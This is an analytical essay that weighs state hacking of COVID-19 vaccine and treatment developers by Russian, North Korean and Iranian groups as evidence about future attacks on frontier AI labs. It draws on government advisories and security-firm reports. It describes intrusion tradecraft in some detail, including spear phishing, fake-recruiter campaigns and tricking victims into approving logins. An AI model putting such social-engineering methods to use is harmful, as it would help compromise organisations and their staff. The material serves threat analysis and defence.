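# State hacking of COVID-19 vaccine and defence research as evidence about threats to AI labs

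## The argument from vaccine and defence hacking to AI labs

In 2020, hackers working for Russia, North Korea and Iran tried to break into companies and institutes that were developing COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. The same three states had been stealing foreign defence research for years before the pandemic, and continued afterwards. Together, these records suggest an argument about AI labs, also called frontier AI developers, which are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If a state hacks vaccine research when vaccines become vital to it, it will presumably hack AI labs once their models become vital too.

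The argument treats several claims as one, though the evidence is much better for some than for others. It sounds plausible, and parts of it are probably right.

### The situation in early 2020

Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. This let developers start designing vaccines without a sample of the virus, and within weeks a few groups had done so, including Moderna, BioNTech and the University of Oxford. Treatments were even scarcer. In May, Claims Journal's *Iran-Linked Hackers Recently Targeted Coronavirus Drugmaker Gilead* (2020) reported an earlier attempt to break into the email account of an executive at Gilead, an American company. It described Gilead's antiviral remdesivir as the only treatment so far proven to help patients. So only a few organisations had the knowledge that every government wanted, and anyone could identify them from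 the news.

Governments were also paying for the work. Microsoft reported in *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop* that Russian and North Korean groups had attacked seven companies in the autumn of 2020, and that several of these companies had contracts with, or investment from, government agencies.

Henderson, Roncone and colleagues (2020), in *Vietnamese Threat Actors APT32 Targeting Wuhan Government*, dated the first intrusions they knew of to January, when suspected Vietnamese hackers began writing to Chinese officials to learn about the outbreak. On 5 May the British and American cyber security agencies publicly warned that "advanced persistent threat" (APT) groups were attacking pharmaceutical companies and research institutes. These are skilled hacking groups, usually working for a state, that pursue chosen targets over months or years.

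### From requirement to use

A state operation begins when someone in government wants to know something and instructs the intelligence services to find it out. This instruction is called a collection requirement. The *Advisory* of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British text of the May warning, judged that the pandemic had "likely raised additional requirements" for APT groups. CISA's *APT Groups Target Healthcare and Essential Services*, the American text of the same warning, uses "interest" instead of "requirements". "Requirements" is the stronger claim because it implies an order. Outsiders almost never see the order, so they infer it from what the hackers do, especially when an existing group turns to a new kind of target, which is called retasking.

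Next the group works out who holds the answer and which staff can reach it. The simplest way to break in is to try common passwords on many accounts. Spear phishing takes more effort, because the hackers write a deceptive message to trick one particular person into giving up a password or opening malicious software. In a fake recruiter campaign, they pose as employers and send job offers to the target's staff.

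*Uncharmed* (Rozmann, Koksal and colleagues, 2024) describes break-ins by an Iranian group, APT42, at legal and non-profit organisations in Britain and the United States in 2022 and 2023. The victims had nothing to do with vaccines, but the paper covers the middle of an operation in unusual detail. The hackers posed as senior people at well-known institutions, writing from addresses such as "aspenlnstitute", with a small L in place of the I. They corresponded with victims, in some cases for weeks, before sending a link to a fake login page that captured the password. The accounts also had a second login check. In one case a fake page meant to defeat it failed, so the hackers logged in with the stolen password, which made the real system ask the victim for approval, and the victim gave it. Once inside, the hackers looked through shared folders, searched for documents on Iran and foreign affairs,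 packed files into password-protected archives and wiped the browser history. They did this mostly with ordinary office software and free tools.

The last step is using the stolen information, which leaves no trace on the victim's network. Someone in the hackers' own country has to read the files, judge their value and get them to a laboratory or ministry that can act on them. *APT43*, a study by the security firm Mandiant of the North Korean group also known as Kimsuky, traced a year of attacks on health and drug companies in detail but left it unclear how the information had benefited the regime. There is plenty of public information on how hackers got in, less on what they took, and almost none on what happened to it afterwards.

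### Attribution and its degrees of confidence

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated degree of confidence, about who was behind an intrusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how American investigators reach one. They first examine the methods and malicious software used, then the servers that controlled the intrusion. They also consider what government and industry know about who would want the victim's data, and they test rival explanations. High confidence means they hold the finding beyond reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives remain possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to somebody but has large gaps.

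British practice separates likelihood from confidence, which this scale combines. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines "highly likely" as roughly 80 to 90% and "almost certain" as 95% or more. It grades confidence separately, by how sound and stable the basis for the estimate is. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, similarly defines "very likely" as 80 to 95% and forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Practice has been looser, and research from the National Intelligence University describes muddled use of confidence statements. Readers therefore cannot convert "high confidence" in a security company's report into a percentage.

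The best-documented accusation of 2020 shows why the wording matters. On 16 July Britain, Canada and the United States accused a Russian group, APT29, of targeting vaccine developers. The UK Foreign Office's *UK condemns Russian Intelligence Services over vaccine cyber attacks* (2020) put the chance that APT29 belongs to Russian intelligence at 95% or more, and the chance that the hackers were after COVID-19 research at 80 to 90%. The Foreign Office was thus more certain of who the hackers were than of what they wanted. Fox and Kelion, in *Coronavirus*, reported Russia's denial and noted that the NCSC did not specify whether any information had been stolen. According to the NCSC's *Advisory* (2020) of that day, the US National Security Agency agreed with the attribution, while the American cybersecurity agency CISA endorsed the technical detail and the defensive advice. The statement from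 CSE, the Canadian signals intelligence agency, nonetheless listed CISA as supporting the attribution.

Blaming a government is a further step. In 2018, Britain named Russian military intelligence, the GRU, as the service behind APT28. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* presented the GRU's responsibility as an intelligence assessment and the Kremlin's as a further judgement by ministers. Lin, writing on attribution for the Hoover Institution, regards this step as in large part legal and political.

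Sources also differ in weight. The Congressional Research Service ranks court findings highest, followed by indictments, official statements, reports from security companies, and press reports citing unnamed officials. By that ranking, the best-known accusations of 2020 have unequal support. Three governments backed the accusation against Russia, while the one against North Korea rested on a disclosure by Microsoft. The Gilead story relied on two unnamed people and a named analyst, who recognised servers that a suspected Iranian group had used before.

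### The groups and their names

Each security company names the activity it sees in its own data, so one group ends up with several names. The table's aliases come from Microsoft's published list. Its attributions of groups to services come from Microsoft's account of British and American attributions for APT29, the British statement of 2018 for APT28, *Not So Lazarus* (Barnhart, Cantos and colleagues, 2022) for most of the North Korean groups, CISA (2024) for Andariel, and Rozmann and colleagues for Iran.

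| Group | Other names | Service it probably works for |
|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Cozy Bear, the Dukes, Nobelium, Midnight Blizzard | SVR, Russian foreign intelligence |
| APT28 | Fancy Bear, Sofacy, Strontium, Forest Blizzard | GRU, Russian military intelligence |
| Lazarus (narrow sense) | Zinc, Diamond Sleet, TEMP.Hermit | Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), North Korea, 3rd Bureau |
| Cerium | Ruby Sleet; matches "Bureau 325" | RGB, in a unit set up for COVID-19 |
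| Andariel | APT45, Plutonium, Onyx Sleet, Silent Chollima | RGB, 3rd Bureau |
| Kimsuky | APT43, Thallium, Emerald Sleet | RGB, probably 5th Bureau |
| Charming Kitten | Phosphorus, Mint Sandstorm, APT35; overlaps with APT42 and TA453 | Iran's Revolutionary Guards; for APT42, their Intelligence Organization |

The rows make the groups look more distinct than they are. "Lazarus" often serves as a label for nearly all North Korean hacking, which *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026) divides into six clusters. The paper also reports that the RGB has been renamed the General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau, and that specialists dispute which bureau some of the espionage groups belong to. Mandiant equates APT43 with Kimsuky and treats a neighbouring group, Konni, as separate, while Microsoft's list puts the name APT43 next to Konni. Cerium is hard to count separately because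 Barnhart and colleagues suspect that its unit drafted people from both Lazarus and Kimsuky, so three North Korean names in a list of attacks on vaccine makers may not represent three independent teams.

### The argument in four steps

1. Russia, North Korea and Iran sent hackers after foreign research once that research had become a national priority for them.
2. Frontier AI is such a priority for them, or will become one.
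3. So they will attack AI labs.
4. What they steal will matter.

If each step is 80% likely given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all of them are true is about 41%. An argument with a chain of steps like this seems stronger than it is, but a 41% chance is no reason to dismiss it.

A list of victims isn't enough to support the claim about past behaviour, because a group that attacks everybody will eventually attack a drug company. The timing of attacks is better evidence. Mandiant found that Kimsuky mainly targeted governments and foreign-policy institutes until October 2020, devoted a significant part of its effort to health and drug companies for the following year, and then returned to its earlier targets. CyberScoop reported a similar shift by APT42 in March 2020. Defence research also fits the pattern, because states have prioritised it for decades and have kept hacking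 it. Visibility bias weakens all this evidence, since the record includes only attacks that someone detects, attributes and publishes, and many people were watching vaccine makers in 2020.

Evidence on whether AI has the same standing in Russia, North Korea and Iran would come from budgets, purchases, new institutions and what leaders tell their officials. Speeches are weak evidence in most countries, but they may be stronger evidence in North Korea, where Clifford and colleagues observe hacking units moving to new missions soon after Kim Jong Un addresses party plenums. Even a state that values AI highly may see no need to steal it from an American company if it can get a good enough model elsewhere.

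The prediction about AI labs is the one that direct evidence could settle, such as an indictment, a government warning or a company's own account of an intrusion. Finding none would be a weaker reason to doubt an attack than it seems. If, for illustration, an attack had a 20% chance of becoming public, someone who thought it 50% likely that one had taken place should lower that estimate only to about 44% after hearing of none. It also matters whether "attack" includes failed attempts, because much of the vaccine record concerns attempts, and Microsoft's protections blocked most of those it disclosed.

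The last step of the argument depends on whether earlier thefts changed what the thief could build. Michael Barnhart of Mandiant told The Record that many recent North Korean military advances came directly from Andariel's espionage (*North Korean hacking group targeted weapons blueprints, nuclear facilities in cyber campaigns*). Nobody has publicly made a comparable case for Kimsuky's year of targeting drug companies. Part of the difference may be due to absorptive capacity, the ability of an organisation or country to understand and use outside knowledge, and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that no document contains. An AI model might require less of both than a vaccine does, because its weights, the numbers learned in training, are the working product, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run it. The comparison has other weaknesses, some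 of which support the opposite conclusion.

The argument depends on the choice of a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely something is in a new one. "States that hacked vaccine developers" is a poor choice because it includes only states that attacked, which makes the rate of attack 100%. A fairer class would include every case in which foreign research became vital to one of these states, whether or not hacking followed, but nobody has compiled such a list. The vaccine cases also all come from one pandemic, so the three states cannot be counted as independent cases. Defence research provides many more cases over a much longer period, but spies have always targeted it, so it cannot show how a state behaves when a civilian technology suddenly becomes important.

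The record of vaccine hacking also includes China. CISA lists a May 2020 warning that hackers affiliated with China had targeted and compromised American organisations doing COVID-19 research, and *Chinese State-Sponsored Cyber Activity* (2020) records charges that July against two hackers tied to China's Ministry of State Security. On the public record, China is also the most active state against AI companies, so there is direct evidence of the threat it poses and little need to infer it from vaccine hacking. That one state hacked vaccine research and then turned to AI firms mildly supports the argument. But China has a large AI industry, with the engineers and computers to use what it takes, and Russia, North Korea and Iran have far less of either. The direct evidence about those three is thin enough that the argument has to rely heavily on the older cases.

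## Russian operations against vaccine developers

Two Russian intelligence services targeted vaccine research in 2020, the SVR through APT29 and the GRU through APT28. Most public information concerns APT29 and comes from an advisory that the NCSC, CSE, the NSA and CISA released jointly on 16 July 2020.

### The July 2020 advisory

The NCSC and CSE judged that APT29 was "almost certainly" part of Russian intelligence and "highly likely" to be seeking research on developing and testing vaccines. They stated that it had targeted organisations in the UK, the US and Canada throughout 2020, and they expected the attacks to continue because the group had more questions about the pandemic to answer.

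CISA issued an alert the same day, *Malicious Activity Targeting COVID-19 Research, Vaccine Development* (2020), but it blamed "a malicious cyber actor" without naming a country. Nine months later, NSA, CISA and FBI's *Russian SVR Targets U.S. and Allied Networks* (2021) attributed attacks on COVID-19 research facilities to the SVR, in the same sentence as the much larger SolarWinds operation.

APT29 got in through flaws in internet-facing equipment and through spear phishing. To exploit the flaws, the hackers scanned a vaccine organisation's internet addresses for vulnerable machines and then used publicly available attack code. The NCSC's examples were flaws in Citrix, Pulse Secure and FortiGate products, many of which let staff connect remotely, and in the email software Zimbra. According to the FBI and DHS's *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) Cyber Operations* (2021), the group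 normally exploited flaws that were already public and that the victim had not patched. It used spear phishing to obtain passwords for internet-facing login pages.

The scanning potentially gave the group access to many systems around the world, most of which were of no immediate use to Russian intelligence. The NCSC thought the group might store the stolen passwords in case those systems became relevant later. If this conjecture is right, the SVR could already hold passwords for an AI lab before taking any interest in it, and might break in very soon after deciding to target it.

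Once inside, the hackers collected legitimate passwords to keep their access, and in some cases they installed their own programs, including WellMess and WellMail. WellMess, a small, general-purpose program, ran whatever commands its operators sent and copied files to and from the infected computer. *Malware “WellMess” Targeting Linux and Windows* (2018), by Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, had already described how it communicated. The infected computer sent what looked like ordinary web requests, with an encrypted identifier in the cookie and the encrypted results of each command in the body. WellMail also ran commands or scripts, and it sent the results to a fixed server. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *WellMail* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, it could also archive files on the victim's machine and send them out.

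Neither program contained anything specific to medicine. The hackers' actions after installing WellMess are better evidence of their intent than a list of victims. The FBI and DHS found that they targeted each organisation's vaccine research repository and its Active Directory servers, which control who can log in to which systems.

### An existing tool and a new target

WellMess was in use before the pandemic. The Japanese researchers Ishikawa and Nagano (2018) traced incidents back to January 2018 in a conference talk, *Let’s Go with a Go RAT!*, and JPCERT/CC confirmed infections at Japanese organisations that July. Attackers used the program sporadically after that. *NCSC report on APT group CozyBear* (2020), by the Moscow-based security company Kaspersky, listed companies and government institutions in the Middle East and North Africa and an IT company in Europe among the victims. Kaspersky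 then saw the number of servers controlling WellMess rise from March 2020.

The rise in servers shows that activity increased but not what it was for, although the British timeline fits it fairly well. According to The New York Times' *Russia Is Trying to Steal Virus Vaccine Data, Western Nations Say* (2020), Ciaran Martin, then head of the NCSC, told NBC News that the attacks on vaccine research first came to light in February. So APT29 seems to have started using the tool against vaccine developers within weeks of the publication of the virus's genome, after two years of using it on unrelated victims.

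Whether this counts as retasking depends on how new the target was. The NCSC already listed health care among APT29's usual targets, along with governments, diplomats, think tanks and energy companies. The FBI and DHS listed government networks, think tanks and IT companies, but not health care. NCSC's *Further TTPs associated with SVR cyber actors* (2021), published that May with American agencies, distinguishes the vaccine attacks from the SVR's standing interests as "time-bound targeting". On this reading, APT29 was given a temporary extra task and kept doing its normal work.

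Russia was also not alone. Axios' *U.S., Canada and U.K. accuse Russia* (2020) cites a New York Times report that more than a dozen countries had redirected military and intelligence hackers to target other nations' responses to the virus. If so, Russia's behaviour in 2020 is poor evidence of any special Russian interest in foreign science, and better evidence of how intelligence services act in an emergency. The argument about AI labs can still hold, because it depends only on that general pattern.

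The agencies also did not explain how they had connected WellMess to APT29, although they published plenty of technical data for detecting the malware. Nobody had publicly made that connection before July 2020, and Kaspersky had found no overlap in servers, code or methods between WellMess and any known group. Outsiders therefore have to take the link on trust. It is probably sound, because intelligence agencies have sources that security companies lack and usually keep them secret, and because the American and British governments repeated the accusation in 2021 and named the SVR.

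### What the hackers obtained

It is well established that Russian hackers targeted vaccine developers and that some of their break-ins worked. The FBI described what the hackers did inside victims' networks. After the July advisory exposed WellMess and WellMail, the NCSC saw SVR hackers installing Sliver, a free tool made for security testers, probably to keep access to some of their existing victims. The NCSC did not say how many of these victims were vaccine developers, and WellMess had also been used against many other organisations.

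There is no public account of which organisation lost what. The agencies named no victims. Robert Hannigan, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The New York Times that the main target appeared to be the University of Oxford and AstraZeneca, which were developing a vaccine together. PoliticsHome's *Britain accuses Russia of ‘despicable’ cyber-attacks on coronavirus vaccine development* reported that British authorities were alerting researchers at Oxford and Imperial College London to the threat, but these warnings are not evidence that anyone had breached either university.

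Official statements about theft are not fully consistent. Martin said no evidence of stolen data had emerged, but on the same day the UK Foreign Office stated that the Russian services "have been collecting information on vaccine development and research". The Foreign Office may have meant "collecting" to include attempts. Some officials told The New York Times that the attacks had not been hugely successful but were widespread enough to justify a joint warning. British officials did not believe the hackers had obtained anyone's confidential personal information, according to Associated Press' *U.K., U.S., Canada accuse Russia of hacking coronavirus vaccine trials* (2020).

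All of these remarks date from July 2020, when the attacks were still going on and investigators may not have finished their work. The FBI's account of hackers targeting vaccine repositories came nine months later. It makes some theft more likely than Martin's comment alone would suggest, but it does not report any.

The agencies saw no sign of sabotage. According to Fox and Kelion, the NCSC said the hackers had not hindered vaccine research, although CSE complained that such attacks "serve to hinder response efforts". Hannigan thought Russia wanted to avoid depending on Britain or the United States for a vaccine.

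Russia denied the accusation. President Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the country had "nothing to do with these attempts", and one Russian official called the accusation an attempt to discredit Russia's own vaccine work, which later produced Sputnik V. The Russian ambassador in London said on British television that the claims made "no sense", while the British foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, said he was "absolutely confident" in them, according to The Moscow Times (2020). The denials are almost no evidence either way, because Russia would have issued them whether or not it was responsible.

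### Password guessing by APT28

The evidence on the GRU comes from Microsoft, which in November 2020 disclosed the attacks on seven companies. APT28 tried to guess passwords, making thousands or millions of rapid attempts.

The companies were in Canada, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Most had vaccines in clinical trials; one helped to run trials and another had developed a COVID-19 test. Microsoft did not say which companies APT28 attacked and which the two North Korean groups attacked, or who carried out the minority of attacks that its protections failed to block.

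A year later Microsoft (2021) listed the countries targeted in the Russian attempts separately: the United States, Australia, Canada, Israel, India and Japan. France and South Korea are missing, so the attacks there may have been North Korean. Britain is missing too, although APT29 was active there. The SVR and the GRU apparently both pursued vaccine research, using different methods and in only some of the same countries. There is no public sign that they coordinated.

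In the same report, Microsoft ranked health care third among the sectors that Russian hackers targeted between July 2020 and June 2021, after government and think tanks, and attributed this to APT28's attempts on organisations developing COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. The ranking is weak evidence that these organisations were a high priority, because it is based on the number of warnings Microsoft sent to customers. Password guessing triggers many warnings, since the hackers try many accounts and expect to fail at most of them. The group behind SolarWinds accounted for 92% of the warnings about Russia, so APT28's attempts on vaccine developers made up at most about 8%, compared with 53% for government organisations.

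Even those figures are weak evidence of what Moscow wanted. The government share had been about 3% a year earlier, and it is hard to believe that Russian spies had so little interest in governments in 2019. The count also begins in July 2020, so it misses the first months of the race for a vaccine, and it includes only attacks that Microsoft itself detects, according to an Associated Press report (Bajak, 2021).

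In the summer and autumn of 2020, around the American presidential election, APT28 was also using the same approach against more than 40 political and advocacy organisations in Britain and the United States, with an automated tool to guess passwords. Guessing a drug company's passwords took little extra effort, so the attempts show that someone had chosen vaccine research as a target but not that it was a high priority.

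### SolarWinds and the rank of vaccine research

The SVR's use of its most valuable access is a better guide to its priorities. In the spring and summer of 2020, while APT29 was attacking vaccine developers, SVR hackers were also getting into networks through SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software many organisations use to manage their computers. The hackers had broken into SolarWinds' software build process and hidden a back door in an Orion update, which customers then installed. About 18,000 organisations received the back door, according to Microsoft, and the operation went undetected until December.

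The hackers made further use of this access at only about 100 organisations, and the NCSC stated that the SVR chose such victims "in line with intelligence priorities". The hackers could have gone after any of the 18,000, so their choice is informative. Nine US federal agencies were among the victims. Menn and Bing (2021), in *Hackers in SolarWinds breach stole data on US sanctions policy, intelligence probes*, cited people involved in the investigation who said that the hackers had taken information on counter-intelligence cases, sanctions against Russians and the American response to COVID-19. Some investigators could see the hackers' search terms, which included "sanctions".

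Bajak noted that the SolarWinds operation mainly breached IT businesses, including Microsoft. Many of these gave the hackers a route to other targets, and the hackers later posed as cloud providers to reach the providers' customers. But the information they sought was largely about government policy. Microsoft classed their search for COVID-19 material, like that for material on sanctions and defence, as espionage for "policy insights". The SVR wanted at least two kinds of information about the pandemic, one about how the American government was handling it and another about how to make a vaccine. The public evidence links SolarWinds only to the first.

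So vaccine research probably ranked below government policy among the SVR's tasks. The difference in methods is weaker evidence for this. The SVR painstakingly compromised trusted software to reach government targets, while it used public attack code and a two-year-old program against vaccine developers. But a service has no reason to use its best method on a laboratory that has left a known flaw open, and corrupting a software supplier takes preparation, for which there was little time once the pandemic began. It is also not publicly known how many vaccine developers ran the infected software, which limits what can be concluded from their absence among the known victims.

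The source code that the SolarWinds hackers took from Microsoft and other technology companies may be a closer precedent for AI labs than anything they took from a vaccine developer. Microsoft inferred that the hackers wanted code to get better at evading detection and to plan further operations, and did not suggest that Russia meant to build a rival product. The SVR might break into an AI company for the same reasons, even if Russia had no use for its models.

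## North Korean operations against vaccine and treatment developers

North Korean hackers seem to have turned to vaccine research about six months after Russia's did. The main press reports date their campaign from August or September 2020. The hackers relied heavily on deceiving staff with fake login pages, fake job offers and fake emails from the World Health Organization (WHO). Journalists named many of the intended victims, unlike in the Russian case, but the reports overlap, so their victim counts cannot be added together.

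### The attempts of autumn 2020

The American security company Cybereason issued an early warning on 2 November. It had found previously unknown spyware belonging to Kimsuky, and it listed companies working on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments among the group's targets, according to *North Korea attempted to hack into COVID-19 vaccine developers data* (Park, 2020).

On 13 November, Microsoft disclosed attacks on seven companies and blamed the Russian group APT28 and two North Korean groups, Zinc and Cerium. Zinc posed as recruiters and sent made-up job descriptions, mainly to steal passwords. Cerium posed as WHO representatives and wrote about COVID-19. Microsoft gave no evidence for its attribution, so outsiders had to rely on its reputation and on what it could see of its customers' accounts.

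Later that month Reuters reported that suspected North Korean hackers had posed as recruiters on LinkedIn and WhatsApp to approach AstraZeneca's staff. At about the same time, South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) told lawmakers that it had foiled North Korean attempts to hack South Korean vaccine developers. DW's *N. Korea attempts to hack coronavirus firms* reports that the lawmakers did not name the companies.

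On 2 December The Wall Street Journal named six drug companies that the hackers had targeted, and Reuters named nine organisations, including those six (Satter and Stubbs, 2020). The Journal's sources said the attacks had been going on since August, and it was not known whether the hackers had obtained anything useful, according to KFF's *North Korean Hackers Target At Least 6 Companies Working On COVID-19 Treatments*. The nine organisations were Johnson & Johnson and Novavax in the United States; AstraZeneca in Britain; Genexine, Boryung, Shin Poong and Celltrion in South Korea; a Boston hospital; and the University of Tübingen in Germany. The hackers had built websites that imitated login pages and tried to trick staff into entering their passwords.

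This attribution has more public support than Microsoft's. Four people who had investigated the attacks spoke to Reuters, most of them anonymously. Reuters also checked public internet records and found that the US government and security researchers had already linked the hackers' domains and servers to a North Korean campaign. Simon Choi of IssueMakersLab, a South Korean security group, attributed the attempts to North Korea as well.

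Choi described an attempt to break into an email account that Celltrion had set up to answer questions about Remsima, an antibody drug then being studied as a treatment for severe COVID-19. The account probably contained few secrets, but the attempt suggests that the hackers were looking for anything connected with COVID-19 treatments, including at companies that were not leading vaccine developers.

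Reuters could not determine whether any of the attempts had worked. Tübingen said its IT staff had blocked all recent attacks at an early stage, and Celltrion said it had blocked several. Genexine knew of a website imitating its login page but had recorded no direct attacks on its staff. Novavax said "these incursions" posed no risk to the integrity of its data. In computer security, integrity usually means nobody has altered the data, so the statement does not rule out copying, though Novavax's spokeswoman may have used the word more loosely. Johnson & Johnson declined to comment.

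A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Microsoft had spotted some of the fake login pages, which helped to prompt its November warning. Microsoft's seven companies and Reuters' nine organisations therefore come partly from the same case, and the attempts that the NIS said it had foiled may be part of it too. The UN Panel of Experts (2021), which monitored sanctions on North Korea, cited the Reuters story and corroborated with UN member states that vaccine developers had been attacked. One drug company told the panel that the threat could have had a significant impact but that it had found no evidence that the hackers had succeeded.

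### From a LinkedIn profile to an infected file

Public accounts of the approach to AstraZeneca's staff are brief, but the method is well documented. *Operation ‘Dream Job’* (2020), by the Israeli security company ClearSky, describes how Lazarus used the method that year, mostly against staff of defence companies.

The hackers began by studying an employee and creating a fake recruiter to suit that person's background. In one example, they copied the LinkedIn profile of a real Boeing recruiter. The main visible difference was the web address, which had a string of numbers in place of the recruiter's full name. They then added contacts from Boeing and from the target's own workplace so the target would see familiar names. This preparation could take weeks or months.

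The "recruiter" then wrote to the employee in English, offering a job and suggesting that they keep the process discreet. Many targets were not looking for work, so the hackers pressed them to at least read the details before deciding. They soon moved the conversation to WhatsApp or personal email, supposedly for privacy, which also took it out of reach of the employer's security software. Some conversations included phone calls, which were risky for the hackers because the wrong accent or slang could have exposed them.

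After days or weeks, the hackers sent a link to a OneDrive or Dropbox file named after the company and the job. They had learned the target's daily routine and timed the message so that the target would open the file at work, because infecting a phone or home computer would not have helped them. In one version, the target received a PDF and a PDF reader that the hackers had altered to run malicious code. In a similar campaign that ESET (2020) investigated, the file opened a document that seemed to list salaries while it installed malware in the background. If a target had trouble opening the file, the "recruiter" would phone to help. Once the hackers confirmed that the target had opened it, they broke off contact and deleted the profile.

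This works largely because an employee considering another company's offer is unlikely to mention it to colleagues, who might have received the same one, or to ask the security department to check the file. But the method takes a lot of labour. ClearSky estimated that dozens of people worked on the campaign and that it infected several dozen organisations.

The vaccine version may have differed in its last step, since Microsoft described Zinc's job offers as mainly a way to steal passwords. Otherwise, little in the method depends on the target's industry, and it should work well wherever recruiters often contact staff, as they do in AI. The method also outlasted the pandemic, and The Hacker News (2026) still listed Operation Dream Job among a North Korean espionage group's activities.

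### A breach at a vaccine company

The best evidence that North Korean hackers got into a vaccine developer is a December 2020 report by Kaspersky, which said Lazarus had breached an unnamed drug company on 25 September. The company was developing a COVID-19 vaccine and was authorised to produce and distribute such vaccines.

The hackers installed Bookcode, a program that let them control the infected computer remotely. They copied the part of the Windows registry that stores scrambled passwords and scanned the network for other machines. They used stolen account details to log in to another computer and run their program there. They also extracted a list of the company's users and computers from its Active Directory. Hackers take these steps before looking for particular files. Kaspersky did not report which research, if any, the hackers reached, so the main evidence of what they wanted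 is their choice of victim.

Kaspersky attributed the breach to Lazarus with high confidence. It had previously concluded that only Lazarus used Bookcode, and one sample shared a lot of code with older malware that Kaspersky associated with the group. Kaspersky also found that the hackers had behaved similarly inside a health ministry they breached in October.

It is less clear how the hackers got into the drug company. Kaspersky's summary describes a supply chain attack through a South Korean software company, which would mean that the hackers compromised a supplier to reach the victim. The detailed account says that Kaspersky could not identify how the infection began. Kaspersky had earlier seen Lazarus use Bookcode against a South Korean software company, and the supply chain explanation may be an inference from that case. The detailed account is safer to rely on.

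### The dispute over Pfizer

The most famous North Korean case, the reported hacking of Pfizer, is also among the least certain. On 16 February 2021 Ha Tae-keung, an opposition member of the South Korean parliament's intelligence committee, told reporters about a closed-door NIS briefing. Cha and Shin (2021), in *North Korean hackers tried to steal Pfizer vaccine know-how, lawmaker says*, reported him saying that North Korea had tried to steal information on vaccines and treatments by hacking Pfizer. ABC 17 News' *North Korean hackers stole Covid-19 data from Pfizer, South Korean lawmaker says* went further, reporting that the hackers had stolen technology.

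After Ha's remarks made headlines, the NIS said it had told lawmakers about attempts to steal vaccine information but had not named any drug company, according to AP's *S. Korea spy agency* (2021). Ha maintained his claim, telling AP that he had seen NIS documents with the words "North Korea stole Pfizer (vaccine information)".

These accounts may be compatible. If Pfizer's name appeared in the documents but nobody said it aloud, the NIS could truthfully deny having mentioned it in the briefing. The denial also concerned what the agency had told lawmakers, not whether anyone had hacked Pfizer, but one version of the AP story summarised it as a denial that Pfizer had been a target.

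Pfizer declined to comment, and nobody has published a date for the attack or any technical evidence of it. Pfizer was not on the lists of December 2020, though these were not presented as complete. *Targeting of Pfizer vaccine data* (2021), an entry in the Council on Foreign Relations' database of state hacking, lists the company as a suspected victim, but it relies on Ha's statement and gives the outcome as unclear. AsiaNews' *Pyongyang hackers attack Pfizer targeting anti-Covid vaccine* presented a North Korean source's account as confirmation, but the source did not know what the hackers had obtained. The account came after Ha's claim had made headlines, so it may not be independent.

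North Korean hackers quite likely tried to break into Pfizer, since they were trying to get into several of its competitors. The claim that they succeeded in stealing from it is based on one lawmaker's memory of a document that the public has not seen.

### A temporary task force

*Assessed Cyber Structure and Alignments of North Korea in 2023* (Barnhart, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of who carried out these operations. It describes the suspected COVID-19 unit, which drew on Lazarus and Kimsuky, as a temporary task force. It also infers new requirements to collect information on vaccines.

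The overlap in malware supports this. Mandiant judged that part of Kimsuky had "almost certainly" worked closely with other units of North Korea's foreign intelligence service. These hackers shared existing malware and wrote new malware for the task. At first they almost exclusively targeted organisations that researched or made vaccines and treatments. Later they targeted defectors, defence, cryptocurrency and banks.

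The news site Daily NK, citing an anonymous source, reported that North Korea had created a hacking unit called Bureau 325 to steal COVID-19 information. RSIS (2022), a research institute in Singapore, dates its creation to January 2021. The attacks had begun months earlier, so if the report is right, the new bureau probably made an existing arrangement permanent. In a later article, Daily NK said the bureau had about 800 people inside North Korea and that a senior party official reported its results to Kim Jong Un. Mandiant observed activity that matched the reports of the bureau, but this does not confirm the headcount or the chain of command.

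This is the clearest case of retasking among the known hacking operations against vaccine research. North Korea could also retask hackers to target AI labs, and security companies might describe the new unit only years later, as they did here.

### Possible motives

North Korea's motive affects what the vaccine cases imply about AI labs. If it hacked drug companies because it urgently needed a vaccine, it would target AI labs only if it felt a similar need for their models. If it wanted something to sell, it would prefer whatever was easiest to turn into money. If it was routinely collecting foreign science, it would probably already be targeting AI labs.

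Mandiant considered support for North Korea's own pandemic response the most likely purpose of Kimsuky's attacks on health and drug companies. The government had a strong reason to want a vaccine, since it had accepted severe hardship to keep the virus out. It had closed the country's borders, and the UN panel found that imports of consumer goods had virtually stopped. North Korea officially reported no cases, but the NIS thought an outbreak likely, according to DW's *South Korea*. In November 2020, state media quoted Kim ordering officials to intensify their work against the virus. The interest in South Korean treatments also fits this explanation, because a country with sick people needs treatments as well as vaccines.

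But a government that believed its borders had kept the virus out could also have waited for other countries to supply a vaccine. North Korea was due to receive about 2 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine through COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme. At two doses per person, that would have covered only about 4% of the population, so the country would still have needed more. Even if North Korea did not plan to manufacture a vaccine, stolen trial results could have helped officials decide which one to import. AsiaNews reported that Kim preferred European and American products to Chinese and Russian ones.

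The lawmakers who attended the NIS briefing in November 2020 attributed the hacking to "paranoia" about COVID-19, and Ha said that Kim was increasingly giving unreasonable orders. This would explain why so many people worked on research that North Korea might have been unable to use. However, DW noted that the NIS had a mixed record, and the agency later disputed Ha's account of the Pfizer briefing.

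The Wall Street Journal reported that the North Korean regime wanted information it "could sell or weaponize". North Korean hackers do steal for money, and ClearSky thought that even the fake recruiters probably used their access to look for ways to steal from the companies they infected. No buyer or sale of stolen vaccine research has come to light, though a private sale might never become public. Selling the research would have been much harder than stealing cryptocurrency, because a buyer would have needed a factory and regulators' approval for a product whose origin it could not explain.

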